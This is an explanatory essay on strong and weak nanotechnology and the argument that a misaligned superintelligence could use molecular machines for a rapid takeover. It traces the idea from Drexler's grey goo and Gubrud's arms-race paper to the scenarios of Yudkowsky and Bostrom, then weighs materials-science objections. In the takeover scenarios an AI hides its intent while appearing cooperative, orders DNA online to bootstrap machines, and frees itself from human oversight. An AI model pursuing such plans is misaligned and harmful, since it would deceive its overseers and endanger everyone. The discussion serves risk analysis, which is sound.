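# Strong and weak nanotechnology, and whether a misaligned AI could use them for a rapid attack

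## What strong and weak nanotechnology mean

Strong nanotechnology is an informal name for designed molecular machines that would outperform living cells in strength, speed, power or the range of things they could make. Nobody has built any. Weak nanotechnology means engineering with existing biological parts, chiefly proteins, DNA and whole cells, at roughly the performance biology already reaches. A good deal of it exists. Since the 1980s, some writers have argued that strong nanotechnology could give its owner power over everyone else within days or weeks. In the version that worries AI researchers, the owner is a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests.

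### Atoms, bonds and the nanometre

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, the DNA double helix is about 2 nanometres wide, and a human red blood cell is about 7,000 nanometres across. A machine a few nanometres across therefore contains thousands of atoms, few enough that a designer could in principle list the position of every one. The hormone insulin has around 800 atoms, the oxygen-carrying protein hemoglobin around 10,000, and the larger machines in a cell more than 100,000. These counts come from *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

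In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Richard Jones, a physicist and long-standing critic of the more mechanical visions of nanotechnology, describes how conditions differ for machines this small. Viscosity has far more effect than inertia, so water acts like a thick fluid. Molecules of the surrounding fluid constantly bombard the machine (Brownian motion), making its parts flex and shake. Surfaces attract each other so strongly that a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

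Two kinds of attraction hold matter together at this scale, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference in their strength. In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons. Breaking a covalent bond between two carbon atoms takes about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). This is over a hundred times the typical energy of random thermal motion at room temperature, so heat alone almost never breaks such a bond. Non-covalent forces, such as hydrogen bonds and the van der Waals attraction between any two atoms that come close, are at least ten times weaker, and often far weaker still. Thermal motion constantly breaks individual non-covalent bonds, so they hold a structure in shape only because many act at once.

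Proteins depend on both covalent bonds and weaker forces. Covalent bonds join every link of the protein chain to the next. The weaker forces hold the *fold*, the three-dimensional shape into which the chain curls. In a reply to *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky put the forces that set a protein's mechanical strength at about a hundredth of those in diamond, and compared a folded protein to spaghetti with static cling. Some proteins also have covalent cross-links between distant parts of the chain, and the If Anyone Builds It supplement notes that these sulfur-to-sulfur links make fingernails harder than skin.

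### How a cell builds things

A cell builds its machines from a linear code. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of unit, abbreviated A, C, G and T. To make a protein, the cell copies the relevant stretch of DNA into a related molecule, messenger RNA. A ribosome, a machine of RNA and protein about 20 to 30 nanometres across, attaches to the messenger RNA and moves along it three letters at a time. Each triplet, or codon, specifies one of twenty amino acids or marks the end of the protein. Small molecules called transfer RNAs bring the matching amino acids, and the ribosome bonds each one to the end of the growing chain. The finished chain folds into a shape largely determined by its sequence.

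A protein's shape determines what it does. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions by holding the reacting molecules in a favourable position and then releasing the product. Others are literally machines. ATP synthase makes the cell's main fuel molecule using a rotor, which a flow of protons turns much as water turns a mill wheel. Kinesin walks along fibres inside the cell carrying cargo, at up to 200 steps a second.

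Yudkowsky and Soares liken the ribosome to a universal 3D printer, but add that it is universal only for the building blocks of life. That is a large caveat, because a ribosome only joins amino acids into chains. Everything else in an organism comes about indirectly, through enzymes and other proteins that ribosomes have made. Wood gets much of its stiffness from lignin, a dense covalent network; plant enzymes make its building blocks and start the reactions that join them. Bone is mineral that crystallises within a mesh of the protein collagen, and enzymes help supply the ingredients. So soft machinery can already make hard material. One of the main open questions about strong nanotechnology is how far anyone could extend this ability, and whether it could ever produce something like diamond to a chosen design.

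### Where the line falls

Strong and weak nanotechnology differ in how well they perform compared with living things, not in size. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, a forum post meant to explain nanotechnology to newcomers, had once thought that nanotechnology differed from biotechnology because its structures were smaller than cells. The commenter wanted an explanation of how custom-built replicating nanobots would differ from custom-built replicating bacteria. Size can't be the difference, since a bacterium is full of machines far smaller than itself. Any important difference would have to lie in what the machines can do.

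Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop the idea of strong nanotechnology, set out ambitious targets for it in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the risks, reproduces the list. It includes materials with a tensile strength above 50 gigapascals, roughly a hundred times that of ordinary structural steel, and production systems that could double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Some bacteria double faster than that, but none makes a material nearly as strong.

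Whether a machine outperforms an organism can depend on the measure. The post *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that tensile, compressive and impact strength are different properties, and that a large diamond crystal does worse on impact than some materials made of protein. The same is true of aircraft and birds. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, aircraft carry ten thousand times a bird's load at more than ten times its speed. A commenter in *For FAI*, a 2013 forum thread on whether AI-risk writers should discuss nanotechnology, replied to the comparison that jets depend on concentrated fuel and a huge industrial base, neither of which birds evolved to use. Jets also cannot find their own fuel or reproduce. *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records Jones's view that molecular manufacturing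 is unlikely to beat organisms *at their own tasks*. Even if he is right, machines could still do better at tasks organisms never took up. But living off whatever is around and multiplying is one of the organisms' own tasks, and it matters a great deal to the argument about AI.

Neither label comes from chemistry or engineering. "Strong nanotech" appears as a casual name for Drexler's vision in a pre-2013 comment in an online argument about AI risk, with no definition given. "Weak nanotechnology" is the natural counterpart, and its meaning is even less precise.

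### The established vocabulary

The word "nanotechnology" has changed meaning. Drexler (2003), in *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, traces it to a Japanese author of the early 1970s, who applied it to precision glass polishing, among other things. In 1986 Drexler used it for nanomachines that build products with atomic precision. Over the next 15 years, researchers extended it to fine particles, thin fibres, chip-making and much else. The public still feared the nanomachines, although laboratories were working on the particles. Drexler accepted the broad sense and proposed calling the original idea "molecular manufacturing". He also suggested "zettatechnology", because a large product would contain about a sextillion designed parts.

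Most of what shops and grant agencies call nanotechnology is the broad kind, which is neither strong nor weak in the sense that matters for AI risk. Jones's examples are stain-resistant trousers, better sun cream and tennis rackets containing carbon nanotubes. These materials have a fine structure but no moving parts. In 2015 the United States budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its National Nanotechnology Initiative, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort toward Drexler's goal.

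The term closest to strong nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), roughly a synonym for molecular manufacturing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes it as a technology that would turn simple, cheap chemicals into a very wide range of high-performance products, using arrays of nanoscale devices to guide the motion of reactive molecules. APM refers to a way of making things, while "strong" refers to how good those things are. Precision alone does not make nanotechnology strong. A ribosome, for example, guides reactive molecules into place and, errors aside, produces a specified molecule.

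Ben Snodin, who has written on the strategic side of the subject, deals with this by dividing APM into three categories. "Core" APM is any system of atomically precise nanoscale machinery that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, precise products. Ribosomes qualify, so core APM exists. "Complex" APM adds very stiff parts, operation in a vacuum, many operations a second, and a hierarchy of larger assembly machines that bring the products up to useful sizes. "Consequential" APM is complex APM that makes high-performance goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less and produces its own weight in products within three days. There are no natural examples of complex or consequential APM. An argument from ribosomes to desktop factories moves from core to consequential APM, but ribosomes only show that core APM is possible.

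Jones himself divides nanotechnology into three kinds. "Incremental" nanotechnology improves materials, "evolutionary" nanotechnology makes small devices such as sensors and quantum dots, and "radical" nanotechnology is Drexler's goal of sophisticated machines that work with atomic precision. Radical nanotechnology is not quite the same as strong nanotechnology, because Jones thinks the most likely way to achieve it is to use soft materials and biological design, starting with parts taken from cells, and much of what this approach produced would be weak nanotechnology.

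Nanotechnology is also described as soft or hard, according to its design style, and as wet or dry, according to its surroundings. Soft nanotechnology follows the principles at work inside cells, such as self-assembly and motors that exploit Brownian motion, while hard nanotechnology scales down mechanical engineering, with gears and bearings in stiff materials. Wet machines, unlike dry ones, need water around them. Robert Freitas writes in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that biology works from recipes, with parts that grow and adapt to one another, whereas mechanical systems work from blueprints, with parts of fixed shape. The best-known designs are strong, hard and dry, but a wet, soft machine that far outperformed anything in a cell would also be strong.

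### Borderline cases

| Case | Material and method | Label | What blurs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA origami | Short DNA strands pull a long one into a chosen shape, in water | Weak | Cells contain no such shapes |
| Redesigned enzyme | A protein with an altered sequence | Weak | It may drive a reaction that no natural enzyme does |
| Enzyme that makes a non-protein material | A soft tool with a product such as lignin | Weak, while cells can make the same product | With a new enough product, it moves toward strong |
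| Diamondoid gear | About 3,500 atoms in a stiff covalent structure, in one Drexler design | Strong | It is only a design, and a lone gear outperforms nothing |

"Diamondoid" means stiff material with dense covalent bonds, like diamond. An enzyme that makes a non-protein material is hard to classify as strong or weak nanotechnology. Suppose someone designed an enzyme that laid down a tough ceramic no organism produces, then used the ceramic to stiffen a better tool, and so on. Each step would look like modest biotechnology, and the result would at some point be strong nanotechnology, but there would be no obvious step at which to change the label.

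In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Drexler also describes a continuous gradient. At the soft end, design is difficult but fabrication is fairly simple, because the molecules assemble themselves. At the hard end, design is simple but fabrication was not yet possible as of 2015. In between, he expects machines that control a molecule's position mechanically and leave its orientation to Brownian motion, with water being eliminated as mechanical parts take over its functions. Jones agrees that the soft end is the better place to start. But a continuous range of definitions is not evidence that soft machines can lead to hard ones, and Jones finds it completely unclear how anyone would get from one to the other, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

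Hybrids are also hard to classify as strong or weak. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* proposes judging a technology by its practical effect. Even if biology is already near the limit for small machines, DNA could store the plans for a power station or a chip factory, and an engineered species could in principle build them. Such a species might replace an industrial economy without containing any diamondoid. One objection in the comments on the post is that this goes far beyond what nature has demonstrated, since fruit flies multiply quickly but do nothing that an AI would need done.

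### The argument in five premises

The case for a rapid nanotechnology attack by an AI runs through five claims.

1. Machines well beyond biology are physically possible.
2. A route leads to them from tools that people have now.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, could travel that route fast and without anyone noticing in time.
4. Replication would then turn a few machines into enormous numbers of them.
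5. That scale would be decisive: whoever held it could defeat all rivals together.

Yudkowsky and Soares affirm all of these in some form, with varying confidence. They think that biology sets only a lower bound on what is possible, and that ribosomes offer a way to make the first precise tools. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could do the engineering quickly, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and the experiments need not take long. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that someone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless the work was done in a secret "Manhattan Project". They had human research in mind, so their view is relevant to the third premise only if an AI would need a similar amount of visible laboratory work.

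Replication matters partly for economic reasons. Yudkowsky explains in *Total Nano Domination* that a software company must still buy chips and electricity from others, whereas a group that could build from atoms would find its spare parts in the environment and could make its own solar cells, so it could grow without trading partners. He adds that self-replication is a very advanced capability that would not come early, and a commenter there expects the first replicators to work only under carefully controlled conditions. If so, the fourth premise requires either a machine that can copy itself outdoors or a great deal of protected factory space.

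The argument depends on every premise, so moderate doubts add up. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 33 per cent. These figures are only an illustration. A low result would count against this route to catastrophe, but it would not show that AI is safe.

A version of the argument that uses weak nanotechnology does not need the first premise and relies much less on the second, because the parts already exist. Replication needs little new engineering, since algae already run on sunlight and can double in less than a day. The last premise becomes the difficult one, because bacteria and algae have been multiplying for billions of years without displacing everything else, and an engineered organism with roughly biological abilities would have to do what they have not.

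All five premises are about what an AI could do. The argument also relies on the assumption that the AI would have goals that such an attack would serve, and the case for that misalignment has to be made separately.

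## How nanotechnology entered the argument about dangerous AI

Misaligned AI entered the argument about nanotechnology late. In the 1980s and 1990s, people who worried about molecular machines were mostly concerned with accidents, malicious users and rival governments. They wrote about AI from the start, but mainly as a tool for designing the machines.

Fears of machines multiplying out of control are older than the idea of nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, cites writers who voiced them in every decade from the 1910s onward. In one story it quotes, automatic factories send out search teams for the planet's last scraps of raw material. Eric Drexler described self-replicating machines the size of bacteria and argued from physics that somebody could build them.

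### *Engines of Creation*

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the assembler, a molecular machine that would build things by moving reactive molecules into place. Some assemblers would be replicators that could copy themselves, and Drexler thought that even early replicators could outcompete living organisms. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He reported that people in the field called this the "gray goo" problem. The name made the point that a replicator could win the competition with life and still be less interesting than crabgrass, and it did not refer to colour or texture. The term appears in only two paragraphs and a note in the whole book.

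Drexler also worried about deliberate use. A state that built assemblers first could use them to make weapons and quickly gain a decisive military force. If it also had advanced AI, it would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers, and so would lose a practical reason to keep them alive. Drexler's account already contains most of the later argument, including machines that outperform biology, replication and an overwhelming advantage for whoever builds assemblers first, but here the advantage goes to a government rather than an AI.

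Drexler separated "technical" AI, which would solve design problems, from "social" AI, which would deal with people, and he thought technical AI would be enough to transform engineering. He also expected AI and nanotechnology to speed each other up, since AI could design better assemblers, and assemblers could build computers that ran a brain-like design over a million times faster than a brain. He listed thinking machines alongside replicators as a basic threat to life on Earth. But he also counted on automated engineering for defence, because his proposed "active shields", a kind of artificial immune system for the planet, would be far too complicated for people to design quickly on their own.

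### Assemblers and war between states

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, discussed the military uses of nanotechnology in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared an arms race between roughly equal powers and was dismissive of exotic weapons. A self-copying germ that targeted people by their genes was possible, he wrote, but it would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose forces no longer depended on people.

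Replication would make the race unstable. If weapons factories could copy themselves, a state that started one copying cycle late would face roughly twice its own force, so each side would have a strong reason to start first. Once both sides had filled the oceans and near-Earth space with small weapons at close quarters, each would also have a reason to shoot first. Nuclear weapons might not deter either side for long. Replicating machinery could dig shelters for whole populations and build missile interceptors in almost any number, and devices the size of tiny insects could disable an enemy's missiles before a war had openly begun. Gubrud concluded that deterrence would become obsolete and that states would eventually need a single shared security system.

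His paper also contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud meant AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can fill essentially any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious. They mattered because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, and Gubrud thought that people had limited the scale of arms production much more than materials had. Full automation would remove that limit even if assemblers proved unworkable, because an automated industrial economy can build another one, though much more slowly than molecular machines could. Gubrud had therefore argued by 1997 that AI could produce the same dangers without any nanotechnology.

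Gubrud did not expect anyone to gain a decisive lead. Being early would be very expensive, so the leader would be at most a few years ahead of rivals who were hurrying to catch up. Its politicians would also probably lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear power. He thought that people who fantasise about future weapons often wrongly assume a one-sided advantage. He was frightened by the prediction, which he connected with the writer Vernor Vinge, that machines would escape human control, but he was more frightened of "a technology committed to warfare and divided against itself".

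Some of these doubts apply less to an AI. A lack of political nerve is a human problem, and an AI that thought thousands of times faster than its rivals could do far more with a few years' lead. But if several developers have AIs of similar ability, Gubrud's picture of near-equals racing each other may fit better than one with a single winner.

### What happened to grey goo

The public paid much more attention to the accident than to the arms race. The magazine *Omni* brought grey goo to a mass readership in November 1986. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the fear more respectable with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* that treated nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics as connected threats. Freitas responded that year with the first quantitative study of how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. Prince Charles then asked the Royal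 Society to look into the risks of nanotechnology, and in July 2004 it reported that self-replicating machines were too distant to concern regulators.

By then Drexler had changed his mind about how to manufacture things. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalls that in 1986 he imagined replicating assemblers making products and more assemblers. Even then, he argued that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and would therefore be "useful but harmless". Further study persuaded him that the approach was needlessly complex and inefficient. In *Nanosystems* he replaced it with a desktop-sized machine, now called a nanofactory, in which conveyors carry parts between specialised molecular tools fixed in place. A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, so production could still grow exponentially, but it could not move around or run on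 materials found in nature.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler set out the safety case for molecular manufacturing in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that manufacturing systems don't need to be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate, and they wanted a ban on building anything that resembled a dangerous replicator. They accepted that someone could build one, but thought it would be very difficult and that few would have a reason to try. They considered military competition a bigger problem.

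Even in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press text about the paper, Drexler says that the laws of physics permit runaway replicators, though news coverage made the paper sound like a recantation. He argued that manufacturers do not need such replicators and were not planning to build them. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the scare had drawn attention away from serious questions, including strategic competition. In 1986 he had warned that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an updated version of this warning that replaces accidents with criminal misuse.

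Drexler blames the grey goo scare on a misreading of his book. This seems only partly fair, since the 1986 text describes omnivorous "bacteria" as well as harmless machines that need special chemicals. He withdrew the idea that ordinary molecular manufacturing would have to operate close to a catastrophe, but not the claim that a replicator could destroy the biosphere. His reassurance depends on what a sensible manufacturer would want, and an AI that wanted a free-living replicator would have the incentive that manufacturers lack. Drexler's reasons for abandoning the design also suggest that such an AI would find it hard to build, because a machine that lives outdoors has to find its own energy and raw materials and carry everything needed to process them.

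The scare did lasting harm to the field. According to Drexler, researchers who worked on particles and coatings resented being associated with ravenous nanobots, and the organisers of the United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative excluded molecular manufacturing from the programme. His account is hardly neutral, but if it is broadly right, experiments are lacking partly because the main funder did not want to pay for them. That makes the lack of experiments weaker evidence that the idea fails.

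### The AI becomes the attacker

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the study of existential risk, treated nanotechnology and AI as separate dangers at first. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* ranks the ways humanity might come to a sudden end. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first, badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, and accidental grey goo is sixth. Bostrom offered this rough order only as a basis for discussion. In his example of a badly programmed superintelligence, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device. He did not specify what it would use to convert the matter.

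In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a sufficiently powerful intelligence might need only a short time, by human standards, to achieve molecular nanotechnology "or some other form of rapid infrastructure". As an example, he described an AI that obtains its first crude molecular machines by ordering custom-made DNA over the internet. He had drafted the chapter by August 2006 for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

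Drexler and Gubrud treated nanotechnology as a means of production that people would own and might use to make weapons. Yudkowsky's chapter treats it as infrastructure for the AI itself, which would let the AI act on the physical world. With fast machinery of its own, an AI would no longer need people to supply its chips and electricity or to act for it at human speed, so people would lose their hold over it. The AI would not have to hate people to harm them, because an indifferent AI might have another use for their atoms.

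Yudkowsky inferred a possible "first-mover effect", in which the future of life from Earth would depend mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. Unlike the contest between equals that Gubrud had feared, this one would be over before a second competitor arrived. Yudkowsky was not certain of this, and he also considered an easier world in which human institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and lend power to the friendly ones. But if rapid infrastructure is available, an AI that nobody has chosen may be able to gain power without humans granting it.

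Bostrom told the story most systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI becomes able to improve itself and does so until it far exceeds human ability. It then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Nanotechnology comes in at this last stage. A replicating weapon needs only a tiny initial stock, which could spread around the world unnoticed and then multiply everywhere at a set time. Bostrom reproduced Yudkowsky's DNA-order scenario in a box, with credit. He also mentioned that an AI could gain power through political manipulation, financial markets or hacked weapons, though he suspected these would be unnecessarily slow. The AI might not attack people at all. Its molecular factories could cover the Earth's surface within days or weeks, and people would die from the loss of their habitat.

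The change in who was seen as the threat also affected views about which technology should come first. Gubrud thought the world might cope better if assemblers came early, because people would have time to get used to an economy that could copy itself before AI sped everything up. Bostrom preferred to have superintelligence first. If it went well, it could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas a world that developed nanotechnology first would have to survive the dangers of both. This order only makes sense if someone can solve the alignment problem in time, and delay might help with that. Bostrom recognised this, so he was not arguing for rushing to build superintelligence.

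### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Some readers who accepted the danger from AI wished that the people warning about it would leave nanotechnology out. The poster who started the 2013 forum thread, who had some background in materials science, argued that AI plus nanotechnology has to be less probable than AI alone, and that glossing over the physics would put off the scientists the movement needed. An AI could take over without it by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. One reply was that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, so at least one would probably work. Some later writers did leave it out. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes humanity losing control to AI systems in a way that involves neither nanotechnology nor biological weapons.

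Yudkowsky kept it, but was more explicit about its purpose. His 2022 post *AGI Ruin* makes the general claim that a sufficiently capable mind with a reasonable connection to the outside world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power independent of human infrastructure. Nanotechnology is his usual example because other people have analysed it in some detail. In his story, solar-powered diamondoid machines spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this his "lower-bound model" of such an attack, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this, and perhaps something better that no human has thought of.

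*AGI Ruin* also describes how nanotechnology might prevent disaster, through a "pivotal act" drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's stock example is to have nanomachines burn all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says that he doesn't actually advocate this, and that it only indicates roughly how much power a real solution would need. He also uses nanotechnology as a measure of danger. He argues that an AI that could build a nanosystem, and either had permission to do so or could get onto the internet and pay someone to help, would already be at the level where a single failure of alignment kills everyone. Developers could not train it on a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so its ability would have to carry over from safer and cheaper tasks. Its good behaviour would have to carry over too, and Yudkowsky doubts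 that it would.

Defenders of the argument sometimes treat nanotechnology as an example of what a superintelligence could do, and sometimes as a lower bound on what it could do. If nanotechnology is only an example, the general claim still holds even if the technology turns out to be impossible, though with one fewer reason to believe it. A lower bound has to be achievable, so nanotechnology can't serve as one if physics rules out the machines, or if building them takes decades of laboratory work that no amount of thought can replace. Refuting the nanotechnology story would remove the most detailed support for the idea that the end could come within days and without warning.

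Yudkowsky and Soares largely accepted the weaker role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The takeover story in the second part of the book deliberately leaves out any general ability to manufacture with atomic precision, whether by ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis (forming chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules). In the book's online supplement, they defend strong nanotechnology at length but write that their guess about it "isn't critical" to the book's argument. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology existed that would let it win immediately.

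They still think a superintelligence would most likely find something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and that an AI with a lead of only months could use that lead to destroy every competitor, human or artificial. Some of their imagery dates from 1986. They describe replicators built from materials such as diamond or iron that would go through living cells as a lawnmower goes through grass, and might consume the biosphere just by gathering raw materials. In their scenario an AI builds the replicators on purpose, so Drexler's point that manufacturers have no reason to make such things is no longer reassuring.

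The authors can consistently expect something worse than the minimum their argument requires. But a takeover without strong nanotechnology needs a separate argument. The AI would presumably depend on human workers, power stations and chip factories for longer, and people or other AIs might notice and interfere during that time.

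## Why designed molecular machines might outperform living ones

The first premise, that machines far better than living ones are physically possible, rests on two claims that Yudkowsky has made for more than fifteen years. One is a chemical claim that flesh is far weaker than the same atoms could be in a different arrangement. The other is that no animal has the stronger arrangement because natural selection has trouble reaching it. Critics trained in physics and chemistry have attacked both claims.

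### The weakest joint

Proteins and diamond both contain carbon–carbon bonds, yet a diamond blade cuts skin. Yudkowsky attributes this to structures failing at their weakest joint, so that steel beams fastened with sticky tape are about as strong as the tape. In this analogy, a protein's chain is the steel, and the weak forces that keep it folded are the tape.

Chemists usually state bond energies in kilojoules per mole, meaning the number of kilojoules it takes to break about 600 billion trillion bonds. Random thermal motion at room temperature has an energy of about 2.5 kilojoules per mole.

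| Attraction | Where it occurs | Approximate energy (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon bond | Diamond; within amino acids | 300–350 |
| Disulfide (sulfur–sulfur) bond | Cross-links in hair, nails and horn | 240 |
| Hydrogen bond | Between parts of a folded protein; ice | 10 |
| Van der Waals contact | Any two atoms that come close | 0.4–4 |

A carbon–carbon bond takes roughly 30 times as much energy to break as a hydrogen bond, and at least 75 times as much as a van der Waals contact. The If Anyone Builds It supplement attributes protein folding mostly to van der Waals forces. An organic chemist who commented on the dispute thought that, in water, hydrogen bonds and the hydrophobic effect (the tendency of water to drive the oily parts of the chain together) are mainly responsible for folding. By the chemist's account, Yudkowsky named the wrong force, but his order-of-magnitude estimate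 still holds.

A physicist who simulates crystals and writes as titotal objected that several of Yudkowsky's statements about chemistry were false. Yudkowsky had contrasted proteins with "covalently bonded" alternatives, but the protein chain is itself covalently bonded. By titotal's rough count, about nine in ten of the bonds in one common folded structure are covalent, and in some proteins disulfide links provide most of the structural support. If heat breaks a protein's weak bonds, the protein will often refold as it cools, because its covalent chain is still intact.

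Yudkowsky replied that the number of strong bonds doesn't matter if weaker bonds break first. He stopped saying that biology relies on ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin is a covalent network. titotal agreed that diamond is stronger than protein by most measures and offered a more accurate wording of Yudkowsky's point. Much of their disagreement was about how to simplify chemistry for the public.

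A more serious problem with the weakest-joint argument is that weak bonds can share a load. The organic chemist gave the example of pulling one strand out of a piece of Kevlar or collagen. A strand longer than a certain length snaps before it slides out, because the hydrogen bonds along it are together stronger than the covalent bond that breaks. The blogger bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, made the same point about wood, where cellulose fibres sit in a matrix of lignin. The fibres have so much surface for their width that weak attractions can transfer large forces between them. Carbon fibre in epoxy resin works the same way.

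Bond energy is also the wrong measure for predicting when something will break. As bhauth notes, the force a bond can resist depends on how steeply its energy rises as it stretches, and a small amount of energy released over a very short distance can require a large force. *Mechanochemistry*, a review of how force affects chemical bonds, describes a bacterial attachment protein that withstands up to 2 nanonewtons, a force researchers had associated with covalent bonds. A network of hydrogen bonds carries the load. The protein's grip depends on geometry, and Dzuba, Deopa and colleagues (2026), who studied it at different temperatures, point out that it binds its target only moderately well.

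Engineers can now deliberately build some of this strength into proteins. *Exploration Editors' Favorite Research in 2025* describes an AI-guided project that raised the number of hydrogen bonds in the load-bearing part of a protein from 4 to 33, and produced proteins that unfold only under forces above 1 nanonewton. *Mesostructured Water Enhances Stability of ProteinMPNN-Designed Ubiquitin-Fold Proteins* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports AI-designed proteins that stay folded above 120 °C. These results support Yudkowsky's view that natural selection left a good deal of room for improvement, but the improved designs are still proteins, so some of the gains belong to weak nanotechnology.

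### Cracks, composites and toughness

Engineers distinguish strength from toughness. Strength is the stress at which a material breaks, measured in pascals. Toughness describes how well it resists a growing crack, or how much energy it absorbs before breaking. Glass is fairly strong but not tough. In most solids, practical strength depends little on the strength of the bonds, because stress concentrates at the tip of a crack and breaks the bonds there one after another.

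Diamond is an extreme case. In *Approaching diamond's theoretical elasticity and strength limits* (2019), Nie, Bu and colleagues carved needles from natural diamond with an ion beam, bent them inside an electron microscope and calculated the stress at which they broke. A needle 60 nanometres wide reached 125 gigapascals, compared with about 20 for bulk diamond in indentation tests. *Chemical vapour deposition synthetic diamond* (2009) reports a maximum of 5.1 gigapascals for single-crystal plates, whose strength was limited by flaws of 0.1 to 5 micrometres. bhauth cites films 6 millimetres wide that broke at less than a tenth of that. The figures below for natural materials and steel come from Karuppusamy, Palanisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Biomimetic and Bioinspired Materials*.

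| Material | Tensile strength (GPa) |
|---|---|
| Diamond needle, 60 nanometres wide | 125 |
| Diamond, single-crystal plate | up to 5.1 |
| Diamond film, 6 millimetres wide | 0.23–0.41 |
| High-strength steel | 1–2 |
| Spider silk | 1–1.5 |
| Bamboo, along the fibres | up to 0.2–0.4 |
| Bone | 0.10–0.15 |

The diamond film is about as strong as good bamboo, while the needle is several hundred times stronger than either. bhauth is right that diamond would be a disappointing material for a skeleton. But parts of a molecular machine would be even smaller than the needle, and pieces that small have little room for flaws, so Yudkowsky's reasoning from bonds works much better for them. *Achieving near-theoretical strength and high elasticity in micrometer scale TiB2 ceramics* reports a similar result in larger pieces of another hard material.

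Even the needles were sensitive to tiny defects, such as the steps one to three atoms high on their surfaces. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, diamond with a perfectly flat surface stretched by about 28 per cent before it began to fail, but a step one atom high cut this to 18 per cent and a step two atoms high cut it to 13.5 per cent. To get the full strength of diamond, a builder would have to put nearly every surface atom in the right place.

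Weak joints can also be useful. *Damage shielding mechanisms in hierarchical composites in nature* reports that the bonding in wood gets weaker at each larger scale. The shear strength (resistance to sliding) is roughly 100 to 200 megapascals between the finest fibrils, about 20 in the lignin around them, and 5 to 12 between whole cells. This helps wood tolerate damage. Bone combines a brittle mineral with protein and has a fracture toughness of 2 to 12 (in megapascals times the square root of a metre), compared with about 1 for the pure mineral. Cracks in bone have to change direction and pull out fibres as they grow.

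Spider silk is tough because it stretches. *Nature's Load-Bearing Design Principles and Their Application in Engineering* explains that its molecules uncoil, straighten and slide past one another, so the thread absorbs 150 to 200 megajoules per cubic metre before it breaks. Diamond barely stretches in everyday sizes, and titotal notes that an ordinary hammer can shatter it. The 60-nanometre diamond needle, however, has a breaking strain of 13.4 per cent. Multiplying that by half its breaking stress gives about 8,000 megajoules per cubic metre at the most heavily loaded spot, about 40 times the upper figure for silk. But the needle stores that energy like a spring and releases it when it snaps, whereas silk turns much of it into heat.

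Yudkowsky's largest concession was about bone. He acknowledged that the ionic bonds in bone mineral are individually as strong as the bonds in diamond. Bone is weaker because of irregularities, fault lines and lower resistance to local deformation, so the explanation for flesh doesn't apply to it. He also admitted that he had not expected a diamond rod to break before a bone under a sudden blow. The supplement to his later book attributes the gap between diamond and wood mainly to the density and regularity of the bonds.

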